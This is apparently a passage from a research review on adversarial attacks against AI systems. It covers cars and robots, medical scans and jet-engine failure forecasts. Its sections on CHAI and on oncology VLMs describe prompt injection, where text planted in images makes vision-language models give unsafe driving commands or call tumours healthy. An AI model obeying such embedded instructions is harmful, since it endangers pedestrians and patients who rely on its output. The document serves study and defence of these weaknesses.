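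Vulnerability also varies between end-to-end models. In *Off the Rails* (2026), the planner DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision in 4.9% of cases without a patch and 22.8% with one. Another planner, GTRS-Dense, was hardly affected by patches but did badly when the attack changed the digital image. *Off the Rails* therefore attributes GTRS-Dense's good result against patches to the limits of the patch rather than to general robustness. The test scored planned paths against recorded drives, so it could not show whether the car would have recovered a moment later.

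### Text taken as an instruction

A VLM can read, so an attacker can try to steer it with written commands, which isn't possible with an ordinary detector. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) added signs with short commands to street photographs and checked whether DriveLM gave the driving command the attacker wanted, such as proceeding while pedestrians were crossing. On the photographs used to develop the signs, it did so 81.8% of the time with the VLM GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL, a smaller model with public weights. They then tried the same signs on new photographs.

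| VLM used by DriveLM | Attacker's command given without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL gave the attacker's command a third of the time with no sign present, so the attack's lower success rate against it doesn't make it the safer driver. The sign raised the rate of that command by 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, models may become easier to attack in this way as they get better at reading.

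The failure differs from that of a detector that misses a stop sign, because the VLM often describes the scene correctly. In one case it noted the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the traffic signals, then chose to turn left across an occupied crossing because it took the attacker's sign for a traffic instruction. The structure of a VLM helps to explain this. Its output is

$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big),$$

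where $f_v$ encodes the image $I$, $f_t$ encodes the developer's written prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ processes both together. Words in the image can therefore influence the answer much as words in the prompt do. A developer can't simply make the model ignore all text in the scene, because a car has to obey a road worker's sign. Still, not every sign worked. DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians in front of one that read "Proceed", but went ahead when the same word appeared in different colours.

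Burbano and colleagues also printed signs for a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another robot. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. GPT-4o identified a possible collision but interpreted the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

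The percentages count the models' commands in response to photographs from the robot's camera, so they are not collision rates. The researchers also ran a closed-loop test in which a simulated drone chose between two roofs. It landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when that roof carried a false sign, and never when the sign was absent. They tested no production cars. Both VLMs were general-purpose models with no further training for driving, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

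VLMs are also vulnerable to patterns without text. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs designed for driving, with patches placed on simulated bus shelters and billboards. In 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, depending on the model, the VLM recommended a dangerous action, either accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning into a barrier. Without the patches, the rate was 3.8% to 6.3%.

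The wrong answers came in streaks of six to eight frames on average, with half a second between frames. Requiring a few frames to agree, as a tracker does, would not have filtered them out. In the pedestrian scenario, the attacks were also highly effective 10 to 25 metres from the patch, where a car at the tested speed of 30 km/h would still have had time to stop, since it needs only 6 to 10 metres to brake.

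LeapVAD, one of the models, has a component that looks specifically for critical objects. The model mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of the attacked frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. The detection figure is approximate because it comes from a search for words such as "person" and "crossing", but the overlap fits what Burbano and colleagues saw. Fernandez and colleagues measured the models' advice, so their results don't show whether a controller or emergency brake would have prevented a crash.

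### Distance estimates from two cameras

Stereo cameras estimate distance by comparing images from two lenses mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the closer it is, the larger the shift. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart, their focal length is $f$ pixels and the object shifts by $d$ pixels, its distance is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

The software finds $d$ by looking for the shift at which a small area of one image best matches the other. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, the shifts $d$, $d+s$ and $d-s$ all match about equally well. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart. An object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels also fit, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

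In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi showed that this weakness affects a range of sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was. The team used a real vehicle and real sensors at a test facility, and also ran simulations. The university says the error is enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, but does not say that the car braked. Rampazzi also points out that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error, so the finding matters even without an attack.

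Not every repeated pattern has this effect. *DepthVanish* tested a pattern simply repeated within a small patch, and the model estimated 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. Rampazzi's team found that a small pattern can be enough if someone places it strategically. The danger seems to depend on the pattern, its position and the software, and a striped fence will often be harmless.

A stereo system needs images from both cameras to calculate distance, so one camera cannot serve as a backup for the other. In a test described in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera distorted the distance estimates, although the other lens was clean. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) shows how such errors affect later stages of the software. Specially textured surfaces on an object caused a complete perception system to miss obstacles,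 which led to faulty path planning.

### Lidar and lane markings

Lidar measures distance from the time $t$ that a light pulse takes to return, using $Z=ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. It doesn't rely on matching patterns, but an attacker can send false pulses. A pulse that arrives 33 nanoseconds too early makes a point seem 5 metres closer. Sun and colleagues review earlier attacks, some of which added objects to the scene while others removed real ones. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended the tests to more realistic conditions, with long distances and high speeds. Other researchers shaped the false lidar data to match the camera images, so that comparing the two sensors would reveal no mismatch. The sensors are then no longer independent safeguards, although the attacker still has to aim a light source at a moving car.

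Lane-keeping systems steer by the markings they detect, so false markings can directly affect the steering. In 2021, Sato, Shen and colleagues showed that patches on the road surface could make a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver had time to react, as *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* recounts. That 2026 study projected false lane lines onto a track in front of a small real vehicle, an attack that required no access to the vehicle's software. The vehicle's steering differed from normal by 0.274 on average, while undisturbed runs varied by 0.018 on the same scale.

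### Small vehicles on real tracks

The projection was one of several attacks in the study, which used a robot about the size of a toy car. A neural network computed a point to steer towards from images of the track. Each run had five undisturbed seconds, then eight seconds of attack, and the researchers repeated each attack ten times.

| Attack | Average steering deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
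| Random noise added to the images | 0.196 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 |
| PGD | 0.419 |
| Overwriting the network's output | 0.723 |

The PGD result is hard to interpret. Each pixel started at a random point up to 1 away from its true value on the network's normalised scale, and the attack's ten steps of 0.01 could then move it by at most 0.1, so most of the perturbation was random noise. A limit of 1 is also large, equal to about 57 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. The attack ran on the robot's own computer, which cut the frame rate by 68.5% and left the robot steering by outdated images.

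All these attacks except the projection require someone to have already broken into the vehicle's software. Such an attacker can overwrite the network's output, which caused the largest deviation and needed no gradients. The study measured steering but did not record whether the robot left its lane or hit anything.

Sun and colleagues produced the clearest system-level effect on real hardware, using a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car, running TCP. The car was supposed to drive straight behind a vehicle with a phone on its rear, and the attacker interfered only by showing patterns on the phone to the car's camera. In the first of two indoor settings, the car's steering angle averaged 1.4 degrees with no pattern on the phone. Patterns changed the average to 20.5 degrees left and then 13.1 degrees right. The car followed the attacker's planned sequence to the end in both settings.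 But it was indoors and had instructions only to go straight, so the GPS rule that protected TCP in Wong and colleagues' simulations presumably had no route to compare the steering with.

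## Altered medical images and whether a clinician would notice

An attacker who wants to fool a car usually has to place a pattern where its cameras will see it. Attacking a medical scan is easier because the scan is a file that passes through several computers between the scanner and the diagnosis, and anyone with access to one of them can change the pixels directly. But a specialist often looks at the same scan, so the harm to patients depends largely on what the specialist can still see in it.

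### Three medical classifiers under attack

Finlayson and Kohane built three yes-or-no classifiers modelled on leading published ones. One checked photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy (a disease of the retina), another checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the third checked close-up photographs of the skin for melanoma. All three used ResNet-50, a standard image network that had first been trained to label everyday photographs.

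The researchers attacked the models in two ways. The first, PGD, changed each pixel by at most 0.02, which people could not see. The second pasted a visible patch onto the image, computed to work on any image and at any rotation. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real medical images that the model associated most strongly with the wrong answer. For the black-box versions, they computed the attack on a second, separately trained model. The table gives accuracy, with the model's average confidence in brackets.

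| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (90.4%) | 94.9% (96.1%) | 87.6% (94.1%) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (90.9%) | 15.1% (92.6%) | 37.9% (92.0%) |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% (97.5%) | 9.7% (83.3%) | 1.4% (97.6%) |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% (80.8%) | 92.1% (95.8%) | 67.5% (85.6%) |

Under white-box PGD, the models were wrong every time and completely confident. The black-box version left confidence within four points of its normal level, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of the errors. The control shows that covering part of the image accounts for only a little of the damage.

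The black-box results are probably better than a real attacker would get, because the second model had the same design as the first. Finlayson and Kohane reply that many medical models share a design, and developers will probably publish it to get through peer review and approval.

### The fraud motive and its weak points

Finlayson and Kohane base their argument about fraud on how American insurers pay, which often depends on the diagnosis. Some providers already practise "upcoding", choosing the billing codes that pay most, and Finlayson and Kohane cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers respond by demanding test results as proof, and Finlayson and Kohane expect them to demand confirmation from an algorithm too.

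They describe several people who might then alter images. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If insurers required a classifier to confirm each case, a dishonest dermatologist could perturb the photographs to get such procedures approved. An insurer could alter images of mild eye disease so that it pays for fewer operations. A drug company could perturb the scans in a trial where a model measures the tumours. An eye doctor could stick a computed patch on the camera lens, so that an outside system reads every image as diseased without anyone editing a file.

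A fraudster could instead submit another patient's scan, but an insurer might detect the swap. Finlayson and Kohane point out that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search its records for duplicates. A perturbed image keeps the patient's distinctive features, so it would pass both checks.

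However, their main premise was a forecast of what insurers would require in future. The Florida dermatologist did not need to alter images, and choosing a better-paid code takes no knowledge of neural networks. A doctor could also use what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The skin classifier got about one in eight unaltered photographs wrong, so a dermatologist who takes several pictures of each mole could submit whichever one gets the desired answer.

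An altered file is also evidence of wrongdoing, whereas a generous reading of a doubtful mole is easy to defend. If the camera stores a hash of every image, a short code computed from the file, an auditor can prove tampering because an edited file no longer matches its code. Finlayson and Kohane recommend such hashes themselves, although a hash would not reveal a patch on the lens.

Their argument is strongest against sceptics who doubt that real attackers can get at a model's input, because a dermatologist who takes the photograph and files the claim controls that input completely. The dermatologist would still not have the weights of the insurer's model and would have to rely on a transfer attack. In 2019 Finlayson and Kohane, with four co-authors, wrote about the subject for a wider audience in *Science*.

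### Why small changes are enough

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked the same kind of network on the same three tasks and looked for the smallest limit on pixel changes that worked. With a limit of one brightness step out of 255, PGD cut accuracy to zero on the eye and chest images and to 0.4% on the skin images. On chest X-rays, a limit of 0.3 of a step cut accuracy from 94% to 0.6%. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps and would round such a small change away, but some medical formats record much finer shades.

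For photographs, they say an attack usually needs more than 8 steps. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks on a model with a thousand labels, while the medical attacker only had to flip a yes-or-no answer. When Kurakin and colleagues accepted any wrong label, their one-step attack halved accuracy on photographs at the smallest limits they tried.

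Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, and the networks respond to large areas of it that are unrelated to the disease, which gives an attacker more pixels to alter. The second, which they give more weight, is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 can distinguish a thousand kinds of object, and here it only has to separate two classes. A network with so much spare capacity can fit its training images with a loss that rises very steeply around each one.

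To look at this steepness, they moved each image in two directions at once,

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon_1 g+\varepsilon_2 g^{\perp},$$

where $g$ is the harmful direction computed from the attacked network and $g^{\perp}$ the one computed from separately trained networks. They plotted the loss for values of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ up to 8 steps. It was fairly flat around photographs and very steep around medical images. The plots confirm that the medical networks are sensitive, but they don't show that size is the cause. For that, the researchers would have had to train smaller networks on the same scans.

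Another of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. They gave the chest model more diseases to distinguish, which should have made better use of its capacity. But under the one-step attack with a limit of 0.3 steps, accuracy fell from 16.3% with two labels to 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 94% to 84%, but that explains only part of the drop under attack.

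### The figures for CT, mammography and MRI

In a Yale study by Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, a perturbation limit of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI. A journal published the study the following year as *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. Reviews often repeat these figures, as Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) recently did in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

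The team trained three networks to decide whether a lesion was cancerous, using 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. They attacked the networks with PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.004 on the change to each pixel is about one step out of 255, the same limit as in Ma and colleagues' main test.

| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
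| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy at a limit of 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Accuracy at a limit of 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy if every answer were reversed | 24.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% |

The last row, which follows from the first, suggests that the MRI network was not the most fragile of the three, despite its accuracy of 6.4%. If an attack reverses every answer of a yes-or-no model, the model becomes right only where it used to be wrong. At 0.004 all three networks were very close to that point, and the MRI network had the lowest accuracy because it had made the fewest errors before the attack. At 0.002 it seems to have resisted best, since its accuracy was still well above the 6.4% that a complete reversal would give.

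Joel and colleagues also compared medical images with ordinary ones, using the same type of network and accepting any wrong label. At a limit of 0.004, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.9% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on handwritten digits. This is better evidence than Ma and colleagues' comparison that medical models are unusually sensitive. Image size may explain some of the difference, because small pictures have fewer pixels over which tiny changes can add up. (Adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy on the scans, but not all of it.)

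The most practical result is a way to find scans that a model is more likely to misclassify, even when nobody has altered them. For each unaltered image, Joel and colleagues measured how small a perturbation would change the model's answer, then set aside the most sensitive fifth. Accuracy on the rest rose to 81.3% for CT, 80.1% for mammography and 98.8% for MRI. Judging from these figures, the excluded fifth must have contained about 85% of the MRI network's errors, 39% of the CT network's and 33% of the mammography network's, compared with 20% for a random fifth. A clinic could therefore use the attack to choose which scans to send to a radiologist, although this would still miss most of the CT and mammography errors.

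### Whether software can detect the changes

Ma and colleagues also found that altered medical images are easier for software to detect than altered photographs. They trained detectors on the attacked network's internal values, mostly those from its second-last layer. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. One detector scored above 99% against all four attacks on all three tasks. On photographs, the same methods often score below 80% against some attacks. A detector trained on the one-step attack also recognised the other three perfectly.

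Their explanation is that the perturbation draws the network's attention away from the disease. When they altered a photograph of a cat, the network's attention moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat, but in the scans it moved from the lesion to tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis. The network normally responds to only a small part of a medical image, so a response spread over other areas stands out.

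A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when altered scans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 98% of altered scans and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, and one scan in a thousand is altered. Among 1,000 scans, it will raise about one true alarm and 20 false ones. That may be acceptable if someone can quickly compare a flagged scan with the original on the scanner, but not if each alarm delays a diagnosis.

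The attackers in this test were also not trying to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues warn that an attack confined to the diseased area might produce a less unusual response. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, built one. Their software first outlines the lesion, then adds a perturbation only inside it:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+M\odot G(x),$$

where $G(x)$ is the computed perturbation and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere. They also penalise changes to the skin's or retina's visible texture. They report that the attack transfers better to unknown models than earlier methods and is harder to see. Detectors also have gaps when nobody is trying to evade them. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* tested several on CT, mammograms and brain MRI, and they performed well overall but had trouble with a subset of the altered images.

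### Models that read scans and text

A vision-language model that describes scans can also read text in them, including text added by an attacker. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) made 594 such attacks on four models from 2024. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. The added instruction was to name the organ but state that it looked healthy.

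The instruction appeared in the typed request, in the image itself or in another image sent just before it. Some versions were large and easy to see, but a busy doctor would probably miss the ones that were tiny or written in dark grey on black. A physician then checked whether each answer mentioned the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
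| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The middle column matters as much as the last one because it shows that the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of the tumours with no attacker involved, even though the tumours were conspicuous. Nobody should have relied on these models alone, even if attacks were unlikely.

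Dark grey text worked about as well as visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate fell from 35% without any instruction to 14% with dark grey text, so the text seems to have had no harmful effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 33% with dark grey text and 58% with visible text. A model that can't read faint text is safe from it, just as driving models that read less well were harder to misdirect with signs.

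Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences. The first added a sentence to the request reminding the model to keep to the highest ethical standards. This cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly reduce it on the other three models. The second used another copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. It also failed for those three models.

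To do any of this, an attacker needs access only to what the hospital sends the model, not to the model itself. Clusmann and colleagues mention attacks through scans that arrive on a disc from an outside clinic and through a malicious browser extension that edits a doctor's request before it leaves the computer.

Later models read scans much better but still have this weakness. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first mainstream model to score significantly higher on that examination with the images than without them. In December 2025, Shiroshima and Takemoto reported in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* that they had tested newer models, including MedGemma, a medical model with public weights, again on 18 cancer cases from the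 same six kinds of imaging. They tried hidden instructions, and also invisible perturbations that they computed on other public models and transferred to the tested ones.

| Model | Success of added instructions | Success of transferred perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

When the attackers used MedGemma's own weights, their perturbations succeeded more than 80% of the time. The success rates for added instructions are in the same range as those for the 2024 models, although the two studies may have counted success differently.

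Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to instructions. The evidence for this is thin, because a difference of 10 percentage points across 18 cases is about two patients, and MedGemma differs from the other models in many ways besides its medical training. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is more convincing. Claude 4 Sonnet almost always withstood the perturbations but followed the instructions about half the time, so a hospital that tests a model against only one kind of attack learns little about how it handles the other.

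The figures for GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models are among the most recent available, but developers have since replaced these models. Work from 2026 is consistent with these figures but doesn't establish how vulnerable today's models are. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several medical models are misled into a wrong diagnosis, on images from mammograms to ultrasound. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, extend the work on added instructions to cover models that advise surgeons.

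### Images that fool only the model

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that a human expert check every critical decision. How much this helps depends on whether the attack changes what the expert sees. A collapsed lung still looks collapsed after a PGD perturbation of one step out of 255. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue that a radiologist may easily catch such an attack, because the model's answer contradicts what the scan shows. Radiologists also have the patient's history and earlier scans, which would expose a crude swap of one patient's image for another's.

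This protection is weakest for borderline images, where a wrong answer from the model doesn't contradict anything the expert can see. Finlayson and Kohane expect a careful fraudster to choose these images. They also point out that a model's advice is likely to be most valuable in borderline cases, so doctors have the most reason to follow it there.

Even with a clear image, the expert has to form an independent opinion. People tend to accept a computer's answer over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias, and Borra and colleagues warn that a model whose reasoning is hidden may make it worse. Suppose that an attack fools the model in a share $s$ of cases and that the clinician then accepts a share $d$ of the wrong answers. The share of attacks that reach the patient is

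$$s\times d .$$

With white-box PGD, the attack's success rate against the model, $s$, is close to 100%, so whether the attack succeeds overall depends almost entirely on $d$, the share of the model's errors that the clinician accepts. A radiologist who writes down a reading before seeing the model's answer may accept almost none of these errors when the disease is obvious. One who sees the model's answer first and accepts half of its errors stops only half of the attacks.

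The experiments with altered scans do not measure $d$. Zhou and colleagues asked radiologists only whether mammograms were genuine, and list the effect on diagnosis as future work. The radiologists in the best-known CT experiment did give diagnoses, but from scans in which the tumours themselves had changed. Neither study shows how often a radiologist who sees an obvious tumour would defer to a model that reports none. It is plausible that clinicians will catch invisible perturbations in clear cases, but these studies do not test whether they will do so or simply follow the model.

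### Images that fool the radiologist too

An attacker can also change the visible signs of disease. *Jekyll* (2021) gives the same financial motive as Finlayson and Kohane but uses a generative model to create images that show a disease. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues did this in three dimensions, adding lung cancer to CT scans or removing it.

Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre, which a neural network fills with tissue that fits the surroundings. The researchers trained one version on cancerous nodules at least 10 millimetres across to add a tumour, and another on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres to add tissue that looks healthy. The software adds noise to hide the blur from resizing, pastes the cube back and repeats the process where necessary. It needs no human help, so malware could run it inside a hospital. In a permitted test,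 the researchers secretly connected a device to a real hospital's CT scanner and altered scans on the network.

They then hired three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. In the first trial, each radiologist diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some were fake, spending about ten minutes on each. They also ran a screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 on the same scans. The table shows the number of patients with a wrong diagnosis, totaled across the three radiologists.

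| Scans | Radiologists wrong | Screening model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, healthy | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists were very accurate on genuine scans but almost always wrong on altered ones. The paper's summary gives slightly higher success rates for removing tumours from scans. The radiologists agreed that all the added tumours needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. None of them suspected tampering, although one noticed some noise where a tumour had been removed.

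The screening model failed on nearly all the same scans. Hospitals that use a model as a second reader hope it will make different mistakes from the clinician. Here the altered scans misled both, so their agreement would only have made the wrong diagnosis look more certain.

In the second trial, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack still succeeded in 60% to 70% of cases when it added cancer and in 87% to 90% when it removed cancer. These are ranges because the paper's summaries give different figures. The radiologists also mistook genuine findings for fakes and had little confidence in their decisions. One learned to recognise a pattern in several of the added tumours, so training may help. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five scans of each type.

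Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test of whether training helps, using mammograms. They trained two networks to insert or remove signs of cancer and tested the altered images on a diagnostic model. The model had read 363 of the original images correctly, but it gave the opposite diagnosis for the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the diagnosis for 42 of 44 images, and inserting them changed it for 209 of 319.

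Five breast-imaging specialists then judged about 440 images, half of them fake. They studied 100 pairs of genuine and altered images, with the difference between the two shown, before judging about 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before and after training | Genuine images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
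| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved after training. The one with 13 years recognised more fakes but failed to recognise half of the genuine images, which is hardly better than guessing. The least experienced reader got worse at finding fakes. The best reader, whose performance didn't change with training, found about 70% of the fakes with few false alarms. The readers' task was to judge whether images were fake, so they knew or could guess that some were. A radiologist looking for cancer in routine work would probably notice fewer fakes.

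Readers in both studies lacked the earlier scans, symptoms and blood tests they would have in a clinic. This information would help more with added tumours than with removed ones. If a doctor orders a biopsy of an added tumour, it will find healthy tissue, so the patient may avoid cancer treatment but will have had a frightening and needless procedure. If a tumour has been removed from the scan, nobody has a reason to order another test, and the error may last until symptoms appear.

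Gilmer and colleagues' objection also applies here. An attacker who can replace a tumour with healthy-looking lung does not need invisible perturbations, because the visible change fools both the radiologist and the model. Invisible perturbations remain useful mainly when the attacker wants the radiologist and the model to disagree, or when no person looks at the image.

### Uses without an independent reader

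Finlayson and Kohane note that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image-reading algorithm allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. It looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, as does one of the classifiers they attacked. If such a system wrongly clears a patient, no specialist sees the photograph.

Automated microscopes that run on a phone could test blood samples for malaria in places with too few trained microscopists. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested three compact models for this task. They rounded one model's weights to 8-bit integers to fit it onto a small device, and examined whether the rounding also made attacks less effective. The rounded model was 97.9% accurate on unaltered images. White-box PGD cut the accuracy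 of this model and one of the other two to zero, but the rounded model kept 81% accuracy when the attack came from a substitute model.

White-box access is easier to get on these phone-based devices than in a hospital, because someone who obtains the phone may be able to extract the model from it. But attackers would have less motive, since few people would profit from a wrong malaria result. For these devices, the attacks may be more useful as a warning about dirty lenses and badly prepared samples. Hasan and colleagues expect both problems in practice, and no microscopist would be there to notice them.

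The fraud that Finlayson and Kohane describe also escapes a clinician's check, this time because the clinician is the attacker. A dishonest dermatologist can treat the patient using the original photograph and send the altered copy to the insurer, where only the model examines it. The insurer could pay its own specialists to review a sample of claims, but they will often see no reason to object if the fraudster uses only photographs of borderline moles.

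## False sensor data and forecasts of machine failure

A false forecast of a jet engine's remaining useful life (RUL) is harder to catch by eye than a wrong reading of an altered medical scan. A specialist can look at the scan and disagree with the model, but few people could tell from weeks of temperature and pressure readings how long an engine will last. However, an engine's readings depend on one another and on earlier readings, which limits what an attacker can send without arousing suspicion.

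### From readings to a forecast

Most research on these attacks uses data from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates a turbofan, a common type of aircraft jet engine. NASA used it to generate records of engines that start out healthy, develop a fault and wear until they fail. The simplest set, FD001, has 100 engines for training and 100 for testing. The test records stop before the engine fails. For each operating cycle, the records list three operating settings and 21 sensor readings, such as temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. Seven of the sensor readings never change in FD001, so researchers often drop them and keep the other 14.

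The model computes a single forecast from a window of recent cycles. A window of 80 cycles from 14 sensors contains 1,120 numbers. To make training examples, an engineer slides the window along each engine's record one cycle at a time and labels every window with the number of cycles left until failure. If an engine failed at cycle 192, the window ending at cycle 150 has the label 42. Some engineers cap the labels, typically at 125 cycles, because an engine in good condition shows too little wear to tell 150 remaining cycles from 200.

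Three types of network are common. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs) read the window cycle by cycle and carry a summary forward. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the window to pick out patterns. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of all three by the root mean square error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2},$$

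where $\hat y_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ the true remaining life. Large errors count heavily. Two forecasts that are wrong by 2 and 14 cycles have an RMSE of 10, although their average error is 8.

### The route to the model

An attacker has to change the readings somewhere between the engine and the model. Mode and Hoque consider the weakest points to be the sensors and the network connecting them to a nearby computer that runs the model. Sensors often have too little space and power for elaborate security, whereas cloud companies protect their own servers. On an aircraft, the network may be a CAN bus, a shared cable over which devices exchange messages. In a 2019 alert, the US government warned that someone with access to certain aircraft could attach a device to this bus and inject false readings.

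The same device could falsify altitude or airspeed. The thesis *Adversarial robustness of deep learning enabled industry 4.0 prognostics* explains that an attacker might target maintenance data instead because defences would probably detect an attack on the flight systems, while a false maintenance forecast has no immediate effect and is harder to detect.

An attacker who has got this far may not need gradients. The thesis also reports a crude attack that added random amounts to the readings from three of the 21 sensors. The GRU's error rose from 7.3 cycles to 43.8 when the attack continued to the end of the record, and to 19.3 when it lasted 20 cycles. The CNN's error rose from 9.9 cycles to 139 under the continuous attack.

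According to the thesis, the random additions were only 0.01% to 0.05%, but a small percentage of a reading can be a large share of its normal variation. Suppose a shaft turns at about 2,400 revolutions per minute and its speed drifts by 1 revolution per minute over the engine's life. A change of 0.05% is then 1.2 revolutions per minute, which is more than the total drift from wear.

### The first computed attacks

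In September 2020, Mode and Hoque published what they called the first study of adversarial attacks on deep learning models that forecast machine failure. They tested the three types of network on the 37 FD001 engines with at least 150 cycles of data, because the models forecast better with longer records. They attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method and its repeated version, both with a limit of 0.3. The table converts their percentage increases into RMSE.

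| | CNN | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| One-step attack | 26.2 (+231%) | 19.5 (+234%) | 17.0 (+194%) |
| Repeated attack | 39.1 (+394%) | 32.1 (+451%) | 31.5 (+446%) |

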